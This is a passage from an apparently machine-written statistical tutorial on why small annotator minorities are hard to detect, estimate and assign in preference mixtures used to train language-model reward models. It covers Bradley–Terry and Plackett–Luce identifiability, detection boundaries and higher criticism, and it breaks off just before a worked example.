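# Statistical limits on detecting small minority groups in preference mixtures

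## Preference mixtures and what it means to find a small group

A preference mixture is a statistical model of a population that contains several groups with different tastes, where nobody has recorded who belongs to which group. The data are choices between pairs of options, and a fitting procedure uses them to estimate how many groups there are, how large each one is and what each one prefers. This matters in machine learning because developers train language models on such choices, usually pooled across many people, and pooling can hide a group that makes up two per cent of those people.

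### Comparisons, scores and reward models

An annotator is a person who gives preference judgements, and a comparison is one annotator's choice between two options. In language-model work, the options are usually two responses to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on responses from many models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the position might have changed since its last update. The annotator preferred the Ramaphosa answer. A comparison records which response the annotator preferred, but not how strongly or why.

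The standard tool for turning such choices into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. Each option gets a score $r$, and the log-odds of preferring one option to another equal the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two options with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a gap of 0.85 gives the higher-scoring option about a 70% chance. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so we can only estimate differences between scores from comparisons.

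A reward model scores responses and is fitted to people's choices between them. Developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, and adjust the weights until the scores make the observed choices as probable as possible. They then train the language model itself to produce high-scoring responses. A preference that doesn't affect the reward model therefore doesn't affect this later training.

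A single scorer applies the same set of scores to all annotators. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) showed that when annotators fall into groups, the pooled preference is the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by their shares, and the best single fit reproduces that average. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gave a more general result. If a single set of scores can represent the pooled choice probabilities, Bradley–Terry training recovers them exactly. Otherwise, it recovers the closest fit that such scores allow.

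### Two hundred people in ten thousand

In an example population of 10,000 annotators, 9,800 belong to a majority group and 200 to a minority group, so the minority share ε is 0.02. We consider only contested comparisons, on which the two groups tend to choose differently, and list the majority's preferred response first for convenience. Each majority annotator chooses the first response with probability 0.7, and each minority annotator chooses it with probability 0.3.

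A pooled model fitted to these data returns a rate of

$$0.98 \times 0.7 + 0.02 \times 0.3 = 0.692.$$

In Bradley–Terry terms, the gap between the two responses is 0.81 instead of the majority's 0.85. Slightly noisier majority preferences would look the same, so the gap alone does not reveal a second group. It could come from a uniform population in which everyone picks the first response 69.2% of the time, or from two equal halves that pick it 90% and 48.4% of the time.

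An analyst could also reasonably guess that a dip of 0.8 percentage points is noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that the median PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores, at least 15 points apart, on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they had rated. With that much inconsistency, such a small dip would not look suspicious. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) raises the further possibility that a forced choice between two options hides people who are indifferent, so that some disagreement reflects no lasting difference between people.

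The pooled model's overall fit gives little sign that it predicts a small group badly. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proved that a single Bradley–Terry model of a mixed population has an error that remains however flexible the scorer is. In this example, that error is only about 1% of the pooled model's average log-loss on contested comparisons, which would fall from 0.617 to 0.611 if the model were given every annotator's group. Nearly all of the error falls on the 200 people, because the pooled model always predicts the first response, which is wrong for them 70% of the time.

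### What linked answers add

Suppose now that each of $n$ annotators makes $m$ comparisons, and that the dataset keeps track of which answers came from the same person. A mixture model has several components. A component is one preference profile in the fitted model, with its own scores and its own weight $\pi_k$, and it may or may not match a group in the population. Write $d_{kj}$ for the score gap that component $k$ gives to comparison $j$, and $y_{ij} = +1$ or $-1$ according to whether annotator $i$ chose the first or the second response. The likelihood of everything that annotator $i$ did is

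$$L_i = \sum_k \pi_k \prod_{j=1}^{m} \sigma(y_{ij}\, d_{kj}).$$

The product sits inside the sum. The model supposes that a person belongs to one group and then answers all $m$ questions as a member of it. If the model treats every comparison as a separate draw, the order is reversed:

$$\tilde{L}_i = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \sum_k \pi_k\, \sigma(y_{ij}\, d_{kj}).$$

Here the person in effect draws a new group before each question. With the running example's weights and scores, the inner sum is always 0.692 for a choice of the first response and 0.308 for a choice of the second, so we cannot use the formula to distinguish two groups from one.

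Published methods differ in whether they link each person's answers. The fitting step in MaxMin-RLHF does, assigning each person to the component that gives the largest product of probabilities over all of that person's answers. MiCRo attaches the hidden group to each comparison instead and lets the mixture weights depend on the prompt. This suits its purpose, since the same person may want different things in different contexts, but it gives up the information in a person's consistency across questions.

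How much information is that? With two linked answers each, the 10,000 annotators would on average divide as follows.

| | Both first | One of each | Both second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups (98% at 0.7, 2% at 0.3) | 4,820 | 4,200 | 980 |
| One group at 0.692 | 4,789 | 4,263 | 949 |

The minority produces a small surplus of annotators who answer consistently, about 31 at each end. The difference is much clearer with ten linked answers. About 92 annotators would then choose the second response at least eight times out of ten, compared with about 19 if there were a single group at 0.692. With only one answer per annotator, the two likelihoods are the same formula, so the data cannot distinguish a mixture from a single group.

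More answers per person also increase the separation between groups, Δ, which most of the theory defines as the distance between two groups' average scores divided by the spread within a group. If an annotator's score is the fraction of comparisons in which they chose the first response, the group averages are 0.7 and 0.3, the spread is $\sqrt{0.21/m}$ for $m$ answers, and Δ is about $0.87\sqrt{m}$, or 0.87 for one answer and 2.8 for ten.

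The usual way to fit a mixture is the EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm, which alternates between estimating each user's membership and refitting each component. Recent methods have a similar structure. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), for instance, jointly refines the assignment of users to clusters and one reward model per cluster, on the grounds that a separate model for each user is unreliable when each user has given few answers.

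### Detection, estimation and assignment

"Finding" a small group can mean three things. Detection is deciding whether a second group exists. Estimation is learning the small group's preferences and its share. Assignment is deciding which annotators belong to which group.

The running example with ten answers each shows the difference between detection and assignment. Detection is easy, since 92 extreme annotators are far more than 19. Assignment is harder, even for someone who knows the true rates and shares. Before any answers, the odds that an annotator belongs to the minority are 1 to 49. Each second-response choice multiplies those odds by 7/3 and each first-response choice divides them by 7/3, so the odds rise above even only with a surplus of at least five second-response choices. With ten answers, that means eight or more. Assigning everyone above even odds to the minority picks out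 the same 92 people, of whom about 77 belong to it and 15 or 16 do not, and misses 123 of the 200 members. With four answers or fewer, this rule never assigns anyone to the minority. It then classifies 98% of annotators correctly but finds none of the group, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of assignment when ε is small.

A larger sample does not raise the limit on how accurately individuals can be assigned to groups. *Information Gap and Feasibility-Aware Inference in Binomial Logistic Mixtures* (Hayashida and Sugasawa, 2026) studies mixtures in which each unit gives $m$ yes-or-no answers. In an experiment with two equal groups that lay close together and 50 answers per unit, a standard model-selection criterion detected both groups 76% of the time with 300 units and 100% of the time with 5,000. The best possible assignment rule, which uses the true parameters, stayed at 67% accuracy,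 where guessing would give 50%. Each added unit contributes evidence that a second group exists, but the evidence about which group a unit belongs to comes only from its own answers. *Detection and Feature Selection in Sparse Mixture Models* (Verzelen and Arias-Castro, 2014) gives the corresponding bound for two equal groups with bell-shaped scores. Even with every parameter known, the error rate is at least the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds Δ/2, which is 31% at Δ = 1 and 16% at Δ = 2.

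Estimation differs from both. It may be possible to learn what a group wants without knowing who is in it, because the linked likelihood weights each person by the probability of membership instead of assigning them to a group. *Optimal Estimation and Computational Limit of Low-rank Gaussian Mixtures* (2022) notes that reliable clustering often needs a much stronger signal than estimation does, and leaves open whether some method could estimate more than two components without meaningful clustering. Assigning people to groups first can bias the estimate. Averaging the answers of the 92 people above makes the minority appear to choose the first response about 16% of the time, when the true figure is 30%, because the rule selected the most extreme members and some unusual majority annotators.

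Misassigned users do less harm when groups are large and most assignments are correct. In *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015) analysed a procedure that first clusters users and then fits Bradley–Terry scores to each cluster. They proved that the estimated scores stay close to the true ones when only a few users are misassigned. However, their clusters are all the same size. A number of misassigned users that would barely affect the scores for a group of 5,000 can be a large fraction of a group of 200.

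*Curse of Heterogeneity* (2018) points out that when the groups in a mixture differ on only a few features, detection is easier than estimation or clustering, so where no test can detect the mixture, no method can consistently estimate or cluster it. But fitting a mixture does not establish that its groups exist, because a model with four components returns four components whatever the population looks like. In *Uncovering latent consensus in heterogeneous populations* (2026), a four-group fit to synthetic data with two equal groups gave weights of 0.397, 0.394, 0.106 and 0.103, and the two small components were fragments of the real groups, fitted to noise. Fitted membership probabilities can also be overconfident. In one of Hayashida and Sugasawa's settings, with 200 units and five answers each, the ordinary maximum-likelihood fit gave 22% of units a membership probability above 95%, while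 the true parameters justified that confidence for only 0.2%.

### Absorption and its causes

Absorption occurs when a fit assigns a small group's members to a component that describes a larger group. In the running example, a two-component fit might split the 9,800 into two slightly different halves and spread the 200 between them, or it might return one component at 0.692 and another with almost no weight. Absorption has three distinct causes, which produce similar results but need different remedies.

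Preference data do not contain enough information to identify a small group if each person gives only one answer, or if people give many answers but nobody records which ones came from the same person. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) observe in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that preference datasets typically lack annotator identifiers. They also prove that, when preferences are linear in a response's features, one comparison per person determines the average preference but not the spread around it, while two make the whole distribution identifiable, meaning that unlimited data would reveal it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) similarly reports that without annotator information, no estimator in a broad class covering most practical methods can recover how much preferences vary, but that paired answers from the same person make this possible. A strong assumption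 can occasionally make up for missing identifiers. In a toy case in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023), a model recovered the separate preferences of two annotators without identifiers because it had the correct account of how each of them made choices, which nobody has in advance for real annotators.

In other cases the data are of the right kind but the sample is too small. With two linked answers each, the minority adds about 31 people to the count of annotators who chose the first response both times. Chance alone moves that count by about 21 in either direction, even after allowing for the pooled rate, so a surplus of 31 is weak evidence. With the same 2% minority, the surplus would reach three standard deviations at roughly 42,000 annotators. Two answers each is a realistic figure. The January 2024 data from LM Arena, a public site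 where users vote between two models' responses, held 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three per user (Aiyer and Shao, 2026, *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*).

The remaining cause is the algorithm, which may settle on a local optimum (a fit that no small change improves) even when the data support a better fit with a separate small component. Restarting from other points may fix this. In some problems, though, a better starting point does not seem to be enough. For the sparse mixtures in *Curse of Heterogeneity*, algorithms that run in reasonable time need a signal stronger than the information limit by a factor of about $\sqrt{s}$, up to logarithms, where $s$ is the number of features on which the groups differ.

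A simulation can often show whether the algorithm caused the failure, because the researcher knows the true parameters and can compute their likelihood. If the true parameters have a higher likelihood than the fit that absorbed the group, the algorithm missed a better solution. If the fit has the higher likelihood, a more thorough search for the maximum would not have recovered the true parameters, and the limitation is in the data. With real annotators, the true parameters are unknown, so researchers cannot make this comparison. They can restart the fit many times, recruit more people, or ask each person more questions, but recruiting does not help if the dataset has only one unlinked answer per person.

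## Identifiability proofs: how many answers each person must give

Identifiability theorems show what unlimited data could reveal about a population. Several theorems for preference mixtures differ on how many answers each person must give, mostly because the questions vary more in some than in others and the models make different assumptions about people. One answer per person is enough in some theorems but not in others, and one theorem requires each person to rank at least four items.

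### Repeating one kind of comparison

If each person in the running example answers once, the data contain one number, the overall rate of 69.2%, and the model has three unknowns: the minority share ε and the two groups' rates $p$ and $q$ (in truth 0.02, 0.7 and 0.3). Every solution of

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\, q = 0.692$$

fits equally well, including $p = q = 0.692$, which is a population with no minority at all. Ten million annotators would give the rate to more decimal places and leave ε, $p$ and $q$ as uncertain as before.

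A second answer from each person adds a covariance. Within a group, one answer tells us nothing about the next, so two answers by the same person covary only because people in different groups have different rates:

$$\mathrm{Cov} = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(p-q)^2 = 0.02 \times 0.98 \times 0.4^2 \approx 0.003.$$

The variance of a single answer is 0.692 × 0.308, or about 0.213, so the correlation between a person's two answers is about 0.015. In a uniform population it would be zero. Two answers per person are therefore enough, with unlimited data, to show that people differ.

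They aren't enough to show how people differ. Two equal groups that choose the first response 74.8% and 63.6% of the time have the same average and the same covariance as the 98–2 split. So does a population with no groups, in which individual rates spread smoothly around 69.2% with a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points. A third answer separates the two kinds of split, as the expected number of people who choose the second response every time shows:

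| Per 10,000 annotators | One answer | Two answers | Three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group at 69.2% | 3,080 | 949 | 292 |
| 98% at 70%, 2% at 30% | 3,080 | 980 | 333 |
| Two equal groups at 74.8% and 63.6% | 3,080 | 980 | 321 |

If the population has two groups, three answers per person give three equations for the three unknowns, and the solution is unique up to the order of the groups. Checking the two-group assumption requires a fourth answer. Four answers per person determine the population average of $(p_i-0.7)^2(p_i-0.3)^2$, where $p_i$ is annotator $i$'s rate, and this average is zero only if everyone's rate is 0.7 or 0.3.

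### Comparisons in every direction

Real annotators answer different questions, and this variety can partly replace repetition. Ge and colleagues represent each person by a unit vector $\theta$ whose entries are the person's weights on $d$ features of a response. A comparison is a direction $q$, the first response's features minus the second's, and the person chooses the first response if $\theta \cdot q \ge 0$. The main assumption is that an experimenter can produce a comparison in any direction.

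One answer per person then identifies the average of θ over the population. Someone with taste θ accepts every direction within 90 degrees of θ, so if the directions are random, the ones they accept average to a vector along θ. Averaging everyone's accepted directions gives the population mean of θ, up to a known constant factor. This is enough to find the response with the highest average score.

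One answer per person does not identify the spread of tastes. If half of the population has taste θ and the other half has the opposite taste −θ, every comparison splits 50–50, whatever θ is. The same cancellation can hide a small minority. Suppose 98% have taste θ and 2% have taste −θ. The 2% and an equal number from the majority together split evenly on every comparison. Any other 4% whose tastes cancel would also split evenly, such as people whose tastes point evenly in all directions. One answer per person is therefore not enough to distinguish a 2% minority that wants the opposite of the majority from a 4% minority with no common taste.

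The proof that two answers per person identify the entire distribution of tastes starts with what single answers reveal. They measure the fraction of people whose θ lies in a given hemisphere, and these fractions determine the population average of any product of an odd number of θ's coordinates, but not of an even number. However, any even product can be written as two odd products multiplied together. For example, $\theta_1\theta_2\theta_3\theta_4$ is $\theta_1$ times $\theta_2\theta_3\theta_4$. Each person's first answer provides information about one factor and their second answer about the other, so the joint distribution of the two answers gives the average of the whole product. Only one distribution of tastes fits all of these averages.

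The running example needed a third answer because its questions were all of one kind and the groups' rates could vary freely. Here the questions point in every direction, and all vectors have the same length, which fixes how decisive a person can be. The main proofs also assume that people never make errors, although an appendix extends them to Bradley–Terry choices.

The theorem gives little information about how many people are needed. The paper's upper bound on the number needed to estimate averages of products of four coordinates to a fixed accuracy grows roughly as $d^2$ if each person gives four answers and as $d^{14}$ if each gives two. A better method might need far fewer people, but the result that two answers suffice is not advice on how to design a survey.

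Ge and colleagues also prove that one answer per person is enough if people answer only when their preference is stronger than some threshold. In the 50–50 example, strong preferences then appear only for comparisons close to the line between θ and −θ, which reveals the line. The result holds for almost every threshold, but the experimenter must control both the size and the direction of the difference between responses.

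*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous preferences. This is compatible with the result about averages because the proof covers more general rewards. A Bradley–Terry probability is a curved function of the score gap, so populations with the same choice rate can have different average gaps. If everyone chooses an option 69.2% of the time, the average gap is 0.81. If half the population chooses it 90% of the time and the other half 48.4%, the overall rate is the same but the average gap is 1.07. Ge and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming vectors of equal length, scores that are linear in known features, and comparisons in every direction.

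### Can more people replace more answers?

A theorem about a related model suggests that adding people sometimes can't make up for getting too few answers from each. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) studies people who prefer whichever item is closer to their own ideal point. Everyone shares one measure of distance, which the analyst wants to learn. If the items are in general position in $d$ dimensions and each person makes $d$ comparisons or fewer, then even infinitely many people reveal nothing about the shared distance. This is true even if they report exactly how much they prefer one item to the other. Each person adds an unknown ideal point, and for any distance the analyst proposes, some set of ideal points explains all the answers.

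This does not conflict with the two-answer theorem. In the proof by Wang and colleagues, the substitute ideal points may depend on which questions each person received. Ge and colleagues assign questions at random, so tastes can't depend on them, and they can pool people who answered different questions. This independence fails in a preference dataset if annotators choose their own prompts and the minority chooses different ones. Wang and colleagues also show that a few answers per person are enough without assuming independence if the items fall into categories that each vary in only a few dimensions. The analyst can then learn the distance within each category and combine the results.

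Learning an individual's tastes is harder than learning the population's. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) show that a person's own weights are identifiable from two-way comparisons if the comparisons vary in as many independent ways as there are weights. They regard this as impractical because a realistic reward model has many weights. With two answers from each person, an analyst might in principle learn that 2% of people hold a certain view without knowing what any particular person wants.

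### Choosing among three options

The main theorem in that paper, which the authors take from econometrics, changes the question instead of repeating it. Each person gives one answer, as in most preference datasets, but chooses a favourite from three responses. Chidambaram and colleagues first show that two-way choices fail, using the same pair of exactly opposed groups. They then show that a single choice among three or more options identifies the whole distribution of weights, under these conditions:

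- The distribution of weights does not have very heavy tails.
- The features of the responses vary freely over a region that includes zero.
- People's weights are independent of the prompts and responses they see.
- Scores are linear in the features, and choices follow the multi-option version of the Bradley–Terry model.

Offering a third option can reveal opposed groups that two-way comparisons hide. Suppose one group gives responses A, B and C the scores 0.85, 0 and −0.85, and an equally large group gives them the reverse. Every two-way comparison splits 50–50 overall, as if everyone were indifferent. When people choose among all three, indifferent people pick B a third of the time, but each opposed group picks it only about 27% of the time because neither group scores B highest.

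The difference is much smaller when the minority is small. A population in which 98% of people have the first set of scores and 2% have the reverse gives the same results on every two-way comparison as one in which 96% have the first set and 4% are indifferent. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* treats this ambiguity, between lasting differences and non-binary answers hidden by a forced choice, as more basic than the question Chidambaram and colleagues ask. The three-way question does separate the two populations, but the rates for B are close, at 26.6% and 26.9%. Among 10,000 annotators that is a difference of 27 people, and chance alone moves the count by about 44.

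### Rankings as linked answers

A ranking is another way to get several answers from the same person. The standard model for rankings is the Plackett–Luce model, in which a person picks a favourite from the full list, then a favourite from what remains, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking an item is proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its score:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_\ell) = \prod_{t=1}^{\ell-1} \frac{e^{r_t}}{e^{r_t} + e^{r_{t+1}} + \dots + e^{r_\ell}}.$$

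With two items, the Plackett–Luce model is the Bradley–Terry model. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, proved that a mixture of $k$ Plackett–Luce models is not identifiable from rankings of $\ell$ items if $\ell \le 2k-1$. Two groups therefore need at least four items, and four are enough. Three groups need at least six.

The proof constructs a case where identification fails, using $2k$ possible groups. Each group ties all the items except one special item, whose score differs from group to group. The probability of a ranking then depends only on where the special item lands, so $\ell$ numbers describe each group completely. If $\ell$ is smaller than $2k$, there are more groups than numbers, so some weighted sum of the groups, with both positive and negative weights, equals zero. Moving the negative terms to the other side gives two different mixtures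 that assign the same probability to every ranking.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a simpler example in *MoPLEx*. Half of one population ranks four responses A, B, C, D and the other half ranks them B, A, D, C. A second population is split evenly between A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. The populations differ only in whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D. Deleting any one response leaves both populations with the same rankings of the remaining three, so they can't be told apart from rankings of three responses. They can be told apart if each person compares both A with B and C with D, either in two separate questions or by ranking all four responses.

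People don't have to rank the whole list, either. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) lists several kinds of partial data that identify a two-group mixture over four or more items. Each person's top three items are enough, and so is a combination of single choices from sets of two, three and four items.

Li and colleagues tested the limit with synthetic data. They represented each response as a list of $k$ integers and had group $c$ rank the responses by the $c$-th integer. They then trained a small language model with the EM algorithm and measured how often it assigned held-out rankings to the right group. With two-item rankings, accuracy for three or four groups stayed near chance even with 100,000 training rankings, but it improved with longer rankings.

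The test's accuracy, however, depends on both how well the fit learned the groups and how much one choice can reveal about them. A two-way choice has only two outcomes, so for any given question, a rule based only on the choice can assign rankings to at most two groups. With $k$ equal groups, such a rule can be right at most $2/k$ of the time, or 50% for four groups, even if it uses the true scores. The observed accuracy of about 25% is well below this limit, so the fit failed to learn the groups, but even a perfect fit would have misassigned at least half of the rankings.

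### Responses that nobody ranked

Li and colleagues propose a method that lengthens short rankings without asking annotators for more answers. A language model generates extra responses, and the method places them, unordered, below the ones that annotators ranked. The paper proves that the mixture becomes identifiable if there are at least $k$ extra responses and their scores all differ within each group. The second condition rules out the tied scores used in the earlier counterexample.

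The proof, though, concerns data in which any response, including the generated ones, could have been ranked first. In the actual procedure, the researchers always rank the generated responses last. This assumption is plausible for most of them, since trained ranking models scored over 81% of them below the existing responses. But it is the same for every annotator, so it adds no data about how annotators differ. If the extra responses improve a fit, the improvement comes from the assumed form of the model.

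The method performed much better than mixtures of Bradley–Terry models in the paper's experiments. Four rating criteria served as the groups in UltraFeedback, a dataset of ranked responses, and twelve demographic profiles served as the groups in the Persona dataset.

| Rankings assigned to the right group | UltraFeedback (4 groups) | Persona (12 groups) |
|---|---|---|
| MiCRo | 26.6% | 19.6% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 27.2% | 18.4% |
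| EM-DPO (from Chidambaram and colleagues) | 26.9% | 18.3% |
| MoPLEx | 70.9% | 57.1% |

Persona contains only two-way choices. With twelve groups of about equal size, a rule that uses only the choice can be at most 2/12, or 17%, accurate. The method's 57% accuracy must therefore come from other information, such as prompts or responses that differ between profiles. Using that information may be useful in practice, but the result isn't evidence that the method recovers groups from preferences alone.

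On UltraFeedback, the method kept most of its advantage without the generated responses, predicting the order of pairs within groups with 70.7% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for the full method and 58–61% for the three Bradley–Terry mixtures. The data were rankings of four items from four groups, and the theorem of Zhao and colleagues requires at least eight items for that many groups. A fit can evidently be useful even where identification is not guaranteed. None of these experiments varied the groups' sizes, so they do not show how the method would treat a minority of 2%.

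### Almost all parameters

The theorem for rankings concerns the worst case. Some mixtures are impossible to tell apart, and the known examples involve special coincidences such as tied scores. A weaker and often more relevant property is generic identifiability, which means that identification fails only on a set of parameter values with measure zero. Scores drawn at random from a continuous distribution would have zero probability of falling in that set. Zhao and colleagues proved that Plackett–Luce mixtures are generically identifiable if $k$ is at most $\lfloor(\ell-2)/2\rfloor!$. With ten items, that allows 24 groups, while the worst-case theorem rules out a guarantee for six or more.

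Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, proved that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models over at least five items is generically identifiable from anonymous two-way comparisons, with only one answer per person. Counting equations and unknowns explains the threshold of five. With $n$ items there are $n(n-1)/2$ comparison rates and $2n-1$ unknowns, namely $n-1$ score differences for each group plus one group's share of the population. Four items give six equations for seven unknowns, and five items give ten equations for nine.

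Having enough equations does not guarantee a unique solution, so most of the proof is algebra to show uniqueness. Zhang and colleagues rewrite the equations as polynomials and choose one specific pair of groups over five items. They use a computer algebra system to verify that the only solutions are the true one and the same one with the groups' labels swapped. A general theorem then extends the result to almost all other pairs, and induction extends it to more items. The proof covers only mixtures of two groups.

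Anonymous answers can reveal a mixture because mixing two groups breaks a rule that holds in a single Bradley–Terry population. In such a population, the log-odds of preferring A to C equal the log-odds of preferring A to B plus those of preferring B to C. Suppose the majority in the running example prefers A to B and B to C with probability 0.7 each, and the minority has the reverse scores. The pooled rates are then 69.2% for both comparisons. A single Bradley–Terry population with those rates would prefer A to C 83.5% of the time, while the mixture does so 83.1% of the time. The running example contained only one kind of comparison, so it could not be tested this way.

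The clue depends on the Bradley–Terry model being accurate. If real choices follow a slightly different curve, a discrepancy of 0.4 percentage points could easily appear in a population with no minority. Linked answers are much less vulnerable to this problem. If questions are assigned at random and a person's answers are independent given their tastes, a correlation between those answers shows that people differ, whatever the shape of the curve.

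The generic theorem covers almost all sets of scores, but one exception is a minority whose scores are the exact reverse of the majority's. As before, 98% with one set of scores and 2% with the reverse produce the same two-way rates as 96% with those scores and 4% who are indifferent, for any number of items. Both are mixtures of two Bradley–Terry models, so the theorem of Zhang and colleagues and the counterexample of Chidambaram and colleagues are both correct. If scores are random, an exact reversal has probability zero, but a near reversal does not, and its two-way rates would be nearly impossible to distinguish from those of a mixture with an indifferent minority.

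### Why group size does not appear

None of these theorems requires a minimum group size. The definitions require only that each group have a positive share, so a mixture that is identifiable with a minority of 20% is usually identifiable with a minority of 0.02%. A smaller group makes the difference between two distributions smaller, but with unlimited data any difference can be detected.

Identifiability is therefore necessary for finding a group but far from sufficient, because finding the group may still require an impossibly large number of annotators or a more accurate model than any available. It also concerns only detecting and estimating groups, not assigning people to them.

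When the minority share ε is small, the covariance between two answers is about 0.16ε, or 0.003 for a 2% minority and 0.0003 for a 0.2% minority. Sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of annotators, so detecting a minority one tenth the size from this covariance takes about a hundred times as many annotators.

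## Detection boundaries: how small and how distinct a group can be

Group size matters when the sample is finite. Chance moves any count of annotators by roughly the square root of that count, and a small group is detectable only if it moves some count by more than this. For simple models, statisticians have worked out the exact detection boundary, which is a line in the group's share and its separation from the majority below which every possible test fails as the sample grows. Most of this theory assumes that each annotator supplies one number with a bell-shaped distribution, so we first have to turn each person's answers into a score.

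### One score per annotator

Suppose every annotator in the running example answers $m$ contested comparisons. Take the fraction of second-response choices, subtract the majority's 30%, and divide by the spread that chance produces in a majority member's fraction. Majority members then score 0 on average with a spread of 1, and minority members score Δ on average, which is about $0.87\sqrt{m}$, as before. Doubling the separation therefore takes four times as many answers. If we treat the scores as normally distributed, detection becomes a choice between two hypotheses about the scores $X_1, \dots, X_n$:

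$$H_0: X_i \sim N(0,1) \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: X_i \sim (1-\varepsilon)\,N(0,1) + \varepsilon\, N(\Delta,1).$$

Detection is possible if some test has false-alarm and miss probabilities that both go to zero as $n$ grows. It is impossible if the two probabilities sum to one in the limit for every test, so that no test does better than ignoring the data.

This is an approximation in two ways. Real scores are whole numbers of choices divided by $m$, and a normal curve describes them poorly when $m$ is small. The boundaries also describe the limit as the number of annotators grows, and 10,000 may be some distance from that limit.

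### When the majority's rate is known

The hypotheses above assume the analyst knows the majority's average exactly, perhaps from an earlier study of people known to belong to it. The simplest test averages everyone's scores. A minority raises this average by $\varepsilon\Delta$, and chance moves it by $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the expected z-score (the shift divided by its chance variation) is $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon\Delta$. In the "dense" range, where the minority's share is above about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and for moderate separations, detection is possible when this quantity is large and impossible when it is small. With 10,000 annotators, $1/\sqrt{n}$ is 1%, or 100 people, so the 200 members in the running example fall in the dense range.

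When each person gives one answer, the expected z-score is 1.75. In the previous section, one answer per person could not identify a mixture. The result here depends entirely on knowing the majority's 70% rate from outside the data. An analyst who believed the rate was 69.2% would see nothing unusual.

### Groups smaller than the square root of n

A minority of fewer than 100 people in 10,000 barely moves the average, so the evidence has to come from the annotators with the highest scores. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, studied this "sparse" range, building on Yuri Ingster's results. They write the share as $\varepsilon = n^{-\beta}$ with $\beta$ between ½ and 1, and the separation as $\Delta = \sqrt{2r\log n}$, using natural logarithms. At $r = 1$, a typical minority member scores about as high as the highest of $n$ majority members.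 At smaller $r$, most minority members are hidden among the majority's high scorers.

We can find the boundary by counting the people who score above a threshold $\sqrt{2q\log n}$. Ignoring factors that grow only as powers of $\log n$, the majority contributes about $n^{1-q}$ people, and chance moves that number by $n^{(1-q)/2}$. For thresholds above their own average, the $n^{1-\beta}$ minority members contribute about $n^{1-\beta-(\sqrt q-\sqrt r)^2}$. The surplus divided by the chance variation is therefore $n$ raised to the power

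$$\frac{1+q}{2} - \beta - (\sqrt{q}-\sqrt{r})^2 .$$

If this exponent is positive at some threshold, the surplus eventually becomes obvious. The best threshold is $q = 4r$, which gives an exponent of $r - (\beta - \tfrac12)$. When $r$ exceeds ¼, that threshold would lie above nearly all the scores, so the best choice is $q = 1$, which gives $(1-\beta)-(1-\sqrt r)^2$. Setting each exponent to zero gives the boundary:

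$$r^*(\beta) = \begin{cases} \beta - \tfrac12, & \tfrac12 < \beta \le \tfrac34,\\[2pt] \left(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\right)^2, & \tfrac34 < \beta < 1. \end{cases}$$

Counting shows only that detection is possible above this line. Ingster analyzed the likelihood-ratio test, which is the best test when $\varepsilon$ and $\Delta$ are known, and showed that detection is impossible below the line.

The threshold $\sqrt{2q\log n}$ equals Δ when $q=r$, so the best choice, $q=4r$, puts it at 2Δ, twice as far out as the minority's average. Minority members are most common around Δ, but so many majority members also score there that the minority's surplus is hard to see. Further out, both groups become rare, but the majority thins out much faster.

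For a group of 10 in 10,000, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.75$. The detection boundary is at $r = 0.25$, or Δ = 2.15, which corresponds to 6.0 contested comparisons per annotator. Each annotator would need to answer about 6 or 7 for the group to be above the boundary.

### Higher criticism

The likelihood-ratio test requires knowing the minority's share and separation in advance, and in practice these are unknown. Donoho and Jin showed that a test called higher criticism succeeds everywhere above the boundary without knowing either. The name comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told of a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and found 11 significant results at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results was itself significant, and Donoho and Jin applied this idea at every significance level at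 once.

For preference data, the procedure is as follows:

1. For each annotator, compute a p-value, the probability that a majority member would choose the second response at least as often as this person did.
2. Sort the $n$ p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(n)}$.
3. At each position $i$, compare the observed fraction $i/n$ with the expected fraction $p_{(i)}$, and divide by the chance variation.
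4. Take the largest result over the smaller half of the p-values:

$$\mathrm{HC} = \max_{i \le n/2} \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\left(i/n - p_{(i)}\right)}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}(1-p_{(i)})}} .$$

5. Compare it with the values that the same procedure gives when there is no minority.

In the running example with ten answers each and a known majority rate of 70%, the calculation looks like this:

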